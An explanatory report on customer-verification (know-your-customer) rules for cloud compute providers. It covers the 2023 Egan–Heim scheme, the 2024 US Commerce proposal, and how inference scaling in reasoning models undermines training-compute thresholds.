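# Customer verification for inference and fine-tuning at cloud compute providers

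## What customer verification at a cloud provider is, and which AI workloads it could cover

Customer verification, also called know-your-customer (KYC), means establishing who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before or while doing business with it. The law requires banks to do this to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed a similar requirement for companies that rent out the chips that advanced AI runs on.

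The early proposals were designed for one computing job, training a very large new model. But customers can also use rented chips to adapt a model that somebody else trained, or to run one or thousands of copies of a finished model.

### What a compute provider sells and what it would check

A compute provider runs data centers full of chips, supplies the electricity, cooling and network connections, and rents the machines to customers over the internet. Advanced AI needs specialized chips, such as Nvidia's H100, and a large data center can hold tens of thousands of them. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw capacity and runs whatever software it likes. The best-known sellers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their customers include small firms without their own machines, as well as large AI developers. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation*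 (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, some of the largest developers mainly use capacity rented from other companies.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what a provider might collect. For a company, this would include its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, and record each one's date of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. Under US financial rules, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would then check this information against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing is for,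 find out where relevant whether the customer is renting the chips on to someone else, and keep the records.

A provider can verify its customers without reporting anything to the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several roles that discussions of KYC often conflate. Record-keeping means storing information about customers and their usage, verification means checking whether that information is true, and enforcement means limiting a customer's access or cutting it off. Reporting is a separate obligation and often unnecessary, since a provider can hold its records until an investigator presents a warrant. A law can therefore set a different trigger for each duty. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024, for instance, combined identity checks on all foreign customers with reports on only some of their training runs.

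For Heim and colleagues, "verification" includes checking what the customer is running, which is much harder to establish than a name and address.

### The 2023 scheme and why training triggered it

Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI when Egan and Heim worked out how a US scheme might operate. They wanted to address two problems. US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could use the same chips through the cloud without anyone being required to identify it. The US government also knew little about who was building the most capable models, at home or abroad.

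Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered providers with enough chips to support a frontier training run, meaning one that produces a model among the most capable at the time. They left open whether it should also cover companies that train on their own machines. It would have applied to both domestic and foreign customers, but only those whose usage reached a threshold. They suggested initially setting that threshold at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

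Providers would need few new systems to apply the threshold, because they already bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into an approximate number of operations if they know the type of chip. Egan and Heim proposed warning customers at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cutting off access for those that reached it without completing the checks. The provider would report customers to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk might include being on the Entity List (foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain US technology), having funding of unclear origin, or requesting far more computing than the current best models need.

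One reason to choose large training runs is that more training computation has usually meant a more capable model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that developers can estimate the amount of computation before training starts and others can verify it afterward, while neither is possible for "dangerousness". The article treats a threshold as a filter that prompts a closer look, not as a measure of risk.

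The other reasons are administrative, and they explain much of the scheme's appeal. Only a handful of models had used as much computation as GPT-4, so few companies would have had to complete any paperwork. Egan and Heim put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and a customer with that budget can afford a compliance department. A training run on this scale also needs thousands of linked chips for a long time. The customer negotiates for them with a sales team, often well in advance, and the provider has its own reasons to find out who will be paying. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, so there would be few doubtful cases.

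They acknowledged that the scheme had gaps. It would miss some specialized models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons, because those models need little computation. A developer could also divide a large job among accounts or providers. Bank customers do something similar, called structuring, when they split large sums of cash to avoid the reports US banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to address this, but doing so might conflict with antitrust law.

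Another worry was that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, reinforcement learning included. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for developers at the same figure. A threshold at the level of GPT-4, which outside estimates put near 2 × 10^25 FLOP, might still catch many of these models. But a threshold that looked safely low in 2023 can miss frontier models three years later, and lowering it brings in more customers.

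Egan and Heim left inference, the running of a finished model, out of their scope, though they thought overseeing it might become useful later. Chip-hours accumulate the same way in training and inference, so a busy chatbot would still eventually pass a threshold meant for training. A provider would need to tell the two apart without reading the customer's data, and Egan and Heim had only promising leads on how to do this, such as looking at how the customer has networked its chips.

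### What the workloads look like on rented chips

A workload is the computing job a customer runs. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and traditionally the largest. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to improve the predictions. Thousands of chips share the work and have to combine their results after every small step before the next can begin, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. This is why Heim and colleagues describe large-scale training as requiring chips in the same place. The requirement may loosen, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that power shortages could push companies to spread single runs over several sites.

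Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on far less data. Reinforcement learning is further training in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score and shifts toward whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Reinforcement learning uses some chips to update the parameters, as in pretraining, and others to run copies of the model that produce the attempts, which is effectively inference.

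In ordinary inference, one copy of the model answers each request. A small model fits on a single chip and a large one may need several machines, but separate copies do not need to communicate. A company that deploys a model to millions of users can therefore spread the copies across buildings, providers and countries.

The orders of magnitude below are typical, not limits.

| Workload | Chips | Duration | Fast links |
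|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | Thousands to tens of thousands | Weeks to months | Across the whole cluster |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | One to a few dozen | Hours to days | Within the group, if more than one |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | Hundreds to many thousands | Days to months | Among chips that update the model; looser for the rest |
| Inference with one copy | One chip to several machines | Seconds for an answer, hours or days for a long task | Within the copy only |
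| Large-scale deployment | As many as demand requires | Continuous | None between copies |

### Two estimates of computation

For training, the standard estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models covers training computation, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats some worked examples. One is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The calculation 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the published figure.

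Another example starts from chip-hours, as a cloud provider would. A small model that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 57 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for four months. That scale supports Egan and Heim's view that a provider would notice.

Inference skips the adjustment step, which leaves

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

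"Active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token. The estimate omits some work that grows with the length of the text, but it is adequate for comparing orders of magnitude. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a demanding case, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters would perform about 6 × 10^18 operations to process that many tokens, so it could repeat the exercise some 17 million times before reaching 10^26 operations.

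So a single task, even a long and worrying one, uses a negligible amount of computation compared with a training threshold. But inference adds up over a deployment. Setting the two formulas equal shows that a model whose parameters are all active has used as much computation in inference as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example, that is about 10 trillion tokens, which a popular service can process. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, cumulative inference computation could exceed training computation by several orders of magnitude.

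Spending gives a rougher picture of how a developer divides its computing between training and inference. Epoch AI attributes about $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 costs to computing for research and training, and about $2.7 billion to inference. The inference figure is estimated from reported revenue and profit margins, and both figures come from projections made near the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall.

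### Who sells, and what the seller can see

A company that rents out raw chips knows who pays, which chips the customer uses, how many, for how long and in what arrangement, and it can measure network traffic. It does not normally see the customer's code or data, because contracts forbid it to look. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which uses hardware features to prevent even the provider from seeing them. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably recognize large-scale pretraining and inference from the outside, but could not learn finer details, such as what data a customer trains on, without access to the job itself. A provider can easily close an account but would find it harder to block one particular model and leave the account open.

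Other companies sell managed fine-tuning or inference. The customer uploads examples or picks a model from a menu, and the seller's software sets up and runs the job, so the seller knows which model is running and whether the job is training or inference. It can often inspect the training examples and the output too, within the privacy terms it has agreed to. Heim and colleagues count such a service as compute provision if the customer has enough freedom to decide what runs on the hardware, but not if it only offers access to a ready-made model.

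Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell this kind of access to their own models. The customer sends a request and gets an answer, and the model's parameters stay with the developer. The developer can monitor how the customer uses the model. BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches courses on AI safety, describes customer checks in which the company could ask for identity documents and intended uses, monitor requests and answers for suspicious patterns, and alert the police. It also points out that such checks would reduce privacy, which matters because some people treat a chatbot as a therapist or a close friend.

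One company can be all of these kinds of provider. Google rents out chips, hosts other developers' models and sells access to Gemini, so a legal duty has to attach to the service rather than the company. Providers that rent out raw chips see the least of what their customers do. They also let customers bring an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run, and in that case there is no developer between the customer and the model who could read the requests.

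Some researchers still support customer checks aimed at training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include them among the tools for halting training runs above a set size. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that frontier AI laws largely assume that capability comes from ever-larger pretraining, while companies have been turning to computation at the time of use. The few companies behind the largest training runs also don't account for most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the remaining capacity may be used for nothing of concern, but a duty triggered by training gives a provider no reason to check.

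## The 2024 US proposal: identity checks for every foreign account, reports only for training

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report a few of them to the government. A foreign customer renting one small server would have had to show who it was, whatever it ran there. The only AI workload that companies would have had to report was the training of a very large model. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs US export controls. Its identity checks covered far more customers than its reports because it was based on two presidential orders, issued almost three years apart for different reasons.

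### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, to address hacking; it did not mention AI. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain records. Some rented through foreign resellers, which made them even harder to trace. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. The rules were meant to give investigators a name and a payment trail, so they would apply regardless of what the customer was computing. The order also authorized "special measures" that let Commerce ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person, or for customers in a whole country, after finding a pattern of malicious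 use.

Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed Commerce to propose requiring providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). The order also called for US providers to make their foreign resellers verify customers and pass on the same kind of reports.

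Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the interim definition covered a model only if it met two tests. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and the training cluster had to sit in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. An H100's published peak speeds run from about 10^15 operations per second to roughly four times that, depending on the number format and the method of counting, so the cluster would need between about 25,000 and 100,000 of them. A run of 10^26 operations on 20,000 H100s would have fallen outside the definition, as would one spread over several sites.

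Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. This helps explain why the cloud duties covered only foreign customers. Biden used a different law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies developing the most capable models report their training plans and safety test results directly to the government. That requirement applied from 10^26 operations, or from 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The interim trigger for cloud providers was also 10^26 operations, but it had no lower threshold for biology models, so a foreign developer could have trained a large one on American chips without the provider reporting it.

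### Whom providers would have had to identify

Commerce proposed requiring identity checks by every US company that sells infrastructure as a service, whatever its size, and counted US resellers as providers. It left out US companies' foreign subsidiaries, after commenters on an earlier notice argued that including them would exceed Trump's order. The rule would cover free trials and the rental of part of a machine or whole servers, and Commerce read the definition to include content delivery networks and proxy services.

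The covered products all let the customer run software "that is not predefined". A customer who rents a chip and loads an open-weight model onto it is clearly doing that. One who sends requests to a ready-made model probably isn't, because the seller has already chosen the software. Managed fine-tuning is harder to classify. Commerce said that "managed" products could count, but a service that accepts only training examples and a few settings may not let customers run their own software.

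A provider would first have determined whether the applicant and all its beneficial owners were "US persons", a term that covered citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. If they all were, the rule would not have applied to the account. The provider could not have relied on the applicant's word alone, and a single foreign beneficial owner would have made a US company's account subject to the rule.

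The provider would have collected each foreign customer's legal name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the places from which the customer would use the service. It would also have logged the IP addresses used to access the account, with dates and times. Organizations would also have had to state where they were formed and who their beneficial owners were. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce dropped them as unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

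The proposal would have required the provider to check this information before opening the account. The provider could use documents, other methods or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would also have needed a written policy for applicants it could not verify, stating when to refuse them, when to allow restricted use while it tried to verify them, and when to close the account. It would have had to recheck its information periodically and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Customers would have had to declare new beneficial owners.

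Each provider would have certified its program to Commerce every year, reporting among other things how many customers it had and how many foreign accounts it could not verify. It would also have listed its foreign resellers, each of which would have had to run an equivalent program. A provider that knew a reseller had left a problem unresolved would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Violations would have carried civil penalties of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and willful violators would have risked up to 20 years in prison.

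This procedure would not have required providers to ask what customers wanted the machines for. Egan and Heim had proposed asking this, but only of customers above a usage threshold. Commerce set no threshold for identity checks, so a foreign student running a small website and a foreign company running 10,000 copies of a model would have gone through the same basic process, though a provider could look harder at customers it considered risky.

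Under the proposal, Commerce could have exempted a provider from the customer identification requirements if the provider ran an approved program to deter abuse, which meant identifying warning signs of malicious activity, detecting them and responding. Commerce would also have considered whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and joined an industry group for sharing threat data. Exempt providers would still have had to report AI training. If the largest clouds had obtained the exemption, they could have stopped verifying foreign customers who ran or fine-tuned models, but not stopped reporting those who trained a qualifying model.

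### What providers would have had to report

The proposal gave a provider 15 days to report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a qualifying model. Commerce borrowed its definition of knowledge from export-control law, under which knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its US provider, which had to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

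Besides the customer's identity, the report would have covered the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the hardware, and how the customer protected its model's parameters from theft. It would also have listed any incidents in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to those parameters. The provider would have had to ask the customer for most of this information.

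Commerce gave four examples of reportable transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the recipient will use them for such training. In a third, a job becomes reportable midway because changes to the training or new findings about the model's capabilities show that it would qualify. In the last, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment housed in someone else's building, and the company doing the training reports, not the building's owner.

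The proposal was much less clear about which models qualified. Commerce's definition started with the "dual-use foundation model" of Biden's order, a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. It added models with other "technical parameters of concern". Either kind also had to be capable of aiding cyberattacks, and the examples given ranged from finding software vulnerabilities to producing disinformation. This condition excluded very little, because almost any good language model can write a convincing fraudulent email. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, noted that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models.

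In practice, a model's size would have determined whether its training had to be reported, but the proposal did not set a threshold. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. It mentioned the computation used to pretrain a model as one possible condition. Publishing the conditions separately would have made the threshold easier to adjust, but it also meant that companies had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing how many of their customers it would affect.

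### Would fine-tuning or generated data have triggered a report?

Commerce defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which covers fine-tuning, even an afternoon of it on one chip. But the model also had to qualify, so whether a fine-tuning job would need to be reported depends mostly on which model the customer starts with.

Suppose a foreign customer fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to write malicious software. The result might be more useful to a hacker than a much larger general model, but it is too small to count as a dual-use foundation model. The provider would have had to report the training only if Commerce had already published some other condition that the model met.

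Read literally, the text would require a report even when a customer briefly fine-tunes an open-weight model whose developer had already used more than 10^26 operations, because the model qualifies and the customer is training it. This reading seems the better one, since nothing in the definitions excludes later training, though it would have produced reports on some trivial jobs. Commerce may not have intended that result. It wrote of computation used to "pre-train" a model, and its examples all seem to concern a developer making a new one.

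In a third kind of case, a customer takes a model somewhat below the threshold and pushes it over with a long course of reinforcement learning. Commerce did not say whether to add the customer's computation to the original developer's. If the two count separately, a customer could use 9 × 10^25 operations to improve a model whose training had already taken as many, and no provider would have to file a report.

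All of this depends on the provider knowing which model is on its chips. A company that rents out raw machines usually doesn't know, and a small fine-tuning job gives it no reason to investigate. Commerce would have required providers to describe the tools they used to detect reportable training, but it set no minimum standard for those tools. The reporting duty would therefore have worked best for large, negotiated contracts.

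A developer can generate training data by having a strong model write millions of worked solutions, then train another model on them. Writing the solutions is inference, not training under Commerce's definition, because the model learns nothing while it answers. It could still be part of a transaction that "could result in" the training of a qualifying model, so a provider that knew about the plan might have had to report it. If the developer generated the data with one provider and trained with another, the first would have seen only a large inference job. Commerce also didn't say whether the operations spent on generating data counted toward a model's total. Reinforcement learning generates data and trains on it in the same job, so it is more natural to treat the whole job as a single process of learning from data.

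The proposal would not have required reports on ordinary deployment at any scale, which is a little odd for a rule about cyberattacks. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer for training a model that might someday help hackers, but not for running a finished model to look for vulnerabilities in American networks. In the second case, investigators could have obtained the customer's name afterward, which was all the 2021 order set out to achieve.

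| Customer and workload | Identity check | Training report to Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign, pretraining a qualifying model | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign, fine-tuning a model that already qualifies | Yes | Probably, if the provider knows |
| Foreign, fine-tuning a small model | Yes | No, unless Commerce had set a special condition |
| Foreign, generating training data | Yes | Unclear; no if the provider does not know its purpose |
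| Foreign, deploying a model at any scale | Yes | No |
| US customer with only US owners, any workload | Only enough to establish US status | No |

### Costs and comments

Commerce did not know how many companies its proposed rule would cover. Its low estimate was 25 providers, assuming that nobody in the United States resells cloud capacity. Its high estimate was 1,837, which included every telecommunications reseller in the country, although Commerce thought most of them would not be affected. The estimated cost therefore ranged from about $271,000 to $171.7 million a year. The higher figure is roughly $93,000 per provider, most of which would have gone on checking new accounts and updating the identification programs.

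Commerce estimated that the industry would have needed about 245,000 hours to set up and start running the programs, then about 84,000 hours to update and certify them. Teaching foreign resellers about the rule and handling reports would have taken another 127,000 hours. Reporting a single training run would have taken about 20 minutes. Checking one new customer would also have taken about 20 minutes, at a cost of $39.

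To estimate the cost of account checks, Commerce assumed that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. That may be reasonable for a small reseller, but it looks doubtful for the largest clouds, which let people all over the world sign up online. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million at Commerce's rate, unless it automated the work. The estimates also cover only staff time, not new software or the loss of customers who give up and go elsewhere. Commerce said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

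Business groups objected to the identity checks themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly, especially burdensome for small companies, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It urged the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and encourage good security practices instead. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the proposed methods would be ineffective. When Commerce first asked for views in 2021, some commenters had similarly argued that capable hackers know how to get past an identity check. A stolen identity or a willing front company may be enough. This weakness is serious when the checks are meant to stop hackers who need one cheap server for a week, but it matters less for a customer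 that wants thousands of chips, since a front company would need a great deal of money to rent them.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took nearly the opposite position from the Chamber in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They considered the identity requirement an important step despite its limitations, but wanted to postpone the AI reports until the United States had persuaded its allies to adopt matching rules. There is a good case for waiting, because a foreign developer planning a large training run can choose among providers in several countries. If only American providers must report the run, the United States may lose both the business and the information.

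Privacy came up mainly in the 21 comments from 2021. Some commenters wanted any data collection to comply with European and Californian privacy law, and others worried about disrupting talks on data flows between countries. Commerce replied that the law either did not protect this information or allowed exceptions for it, and proposed limits on who could see the records. The proposal would also have affected Americans, because a provider has to collect some information from everybody to find out who is foreign. Commerce asked whether it should require providers to delete the data of customers who turned out to be US persons.

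### What happened to the proposal

Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce did not issue a final rule before the change of administration. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the specific provisions on foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place. In March 2026, he extended the cyber emergency underlying that order for another year, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026).

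Commerce appears not to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as proposed in early 2025, and a year later FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) showed no final rule. As of late 2026 the proposal is probably dormant, and US providers have no duty under it to verify anyone.

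Commerce could still revive the identity-check half of the proposal, because the 2021 instruction to propose it is still in effect. A final rule limited to that half would apply equally to foreign customers who train, fine-tune or run models, and the government would receive no reports about their workloads. But when Commerce returned to rented chips in November 2026, it started a separate rule under export-control law, which the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

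## Reasoning models: capability bought with computation at the time of use

When Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, the usual way to get better answers from AI was to train a larger model. Eight months later OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Its score on a difficult mathematics exam rose with more reinforcement learning, and also when the finished model used more computation on each question. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works similarly. Both models are now old, and this kind of reasoning has become standard.

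A customer can therefore get more out of a model without training anything, and without triggering a duty tied to training.

### How extra computation improves an answer

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. An answer of 100,000 tokens uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as one of 1,000. The model can use the extra tokens to break the problem into parts, notice a mistake and try something else. Earlier models gained little from longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning made models better at using the additional computation, according to *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

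Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 percent. Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out the right answer. A computer can check a formal proof or run a piece of code, but there is no comparable test for a business plan. These figures also overstate the chance of success, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

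Agents use both methods. The model runs in a loop with software tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, sometimes for hours.

None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so none of them adds to its training total.

### What the gains cost

The most dramatic early result was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's small reasoning models scored between 8 and 13 percent, and its later o3 model scored between 76 and 88 percent with up to 10,000 times as much computation. Because these were different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added computation.

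Goemans and colleagues give two results from 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Qwen3-4B, with only 4 billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it repeatedly combined its own candidate solutions into better ones.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides the most useful measurements for judging training thresholds. It compares public test results for models with different amounts of training. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed about 111,000 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token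 counts differ by a factor of about 14. Either figure fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a developer could cut training computation by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much computation for inference.

Anyone with only a few questions to answer saves far more computation in training than they use in extra inference. If both models had 100 billion active parameters, the extra 1.5 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^17 operations, while the saving in training is 9 × 10^24. The customer could repeat the whole test 30 million times before the extra inference used up the saving.

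Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, although newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened. Models with more training also scored higher at any given token budget. The benefit also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much computation to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. For the same proportional increase in tokens, the larger model gained about five times as much on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test.

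### Toby Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, examined how inference scaling would affect regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Reports at the time suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing gains and that companies were turning to inference. Ord argued that the effects would depend on whether companies used the additional inference to answer users or to make the next model.

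Suppose AI companies spend the extra computation on users, and each answer takes a hundred times as much as before. A company that has just finished training a model could then run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, so the model would have less immediate impact. The first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them. Stealing a model's parameters or downloading an open-weight model would be less worthwhile, because whoever did so would still have to pay for the inference. Wealthier users would get better answers, and smaller companies might find it easier to compete, since less of the total cost would come before the first sale. Companies could also spread inference over many sites, so governments would learn less by watching the largest data centers.

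Training thresholds would suffer too. Ord suggested a rule of thumb for comparing models:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

If a model trained with 10^24 operations is given 10,000 times the usual inference, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 operations. Its training compute would have fallen below both the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and the threshold of 10^26 in Biden's order.

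*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. Ord thought inference would be hard to include in a legal threshold. A model has one training total, but the amount of inference depends on who is using it and for what, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. He considered keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That distinction would have been meaningful in early 2025, but most leading models now reason, so adding the second threshold would have nearly the same effect as lowering the first.

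The effects are less clear if companies use the additional inference during training. Long reasoning and automatic checks could produce better training data, which would bring back the large training runs that thresholds were designed to catch.

They could also repeat the process many times, a technique called iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind used it to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, and used the improved network to guide the next round. Within 72 hours the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was far stronger than any human player with search, and still roughly as good as a professional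 without it.

Ord argued that if this worked for language models, AI could improve much faster, and the resulting models might need little extra inference when people used them. The inference used in training would count toward the European threshold. But the European duties begin when a company puts the model on the market, so a developer could use a far stronger model internally without anyone outside knowing.

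The evidence for this second possibility is still indirect. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of tests was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes it much cheaper to produce solutions for training. Developers are also training smaller models on more data, which makes inference cheaper. Both trends would help a company that wanted to run such a loop, but they don't show that any company is doing so.

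*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version that GovAI published that October, makes more cautious claims about the effects of inference at deployment. Ord had earlier written of "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds, but now wrote that inference would "complicate" it. He added that governments need not abandon thresholds, because models with large training budgets also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. Regulators could instead test models with large inference budgets. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference into account, and the Act lets regulators designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

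Ord also qualified his point about stolen and open-weight models. Someone who wants help making one weapon does not need to serve millions of users, so they can use a great deal of computation on each question. More models therefore become useful to that person, even if the parameters are worth less to a business.

The October version is more pessimistic about customer verification. It adds that many more companies can supply inference than can host a frontier training run, so know-your-customer rules will probably do less to control the spread of AI.

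### Testing the claim of "threshold decoupling"

In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi calls the problem "threshold decoupling". A developer trains a model using less computation than the legal threshold, then relies on extended inference to match frontier models without facing the stricter rules. The poster's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, and matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1.

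R1 shows that a developer could reach the frontier of early 2025 with training compute below the 10^26 threshold. It is weaker evidence that inference compute made the difference, because o1 also reasons at length. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so o1 may also have been below the threshold. Better training methods could explain much of the result.

Ruiloba Portilla's comparison is a better test because it measures how much inference is needed to make up for less training. The result is close to Ord's rule, which implies that a tenfold reduction in training requires about 27 times as much inference. But Ord's example requires that rate to hold across a thousandfold difference in training, and the plateaus make this doubtful. The evidence therefore supports threshold decoupling across about one order of magnitude, but not three. A tenfold reduction is still enough to take a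 developer from just above the European threshold to well below it.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because most of the training totals for closed models are estimates, the tests lean toward science and mathematics, and some of the models with less training may have benefited from newer methods. Ruiloba Portilla's data also leave out the method of making repeated attempts and selecting among them. That method could matter a lot for finding software vulnerabilities, where an agent can test whether each attack works.

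Caparelli Piochi also argues that agents make the problem worse, since one task can involve hundreds of calls to a model and the total computation for inference can far exceed that used in training. Inference can exceed training over a whole deployment, but not in a single task. Five hundred calls of 100,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters, take about 10^19 operations. An agent would have to do 350,000 such tasks to equal the computation used to train R1.

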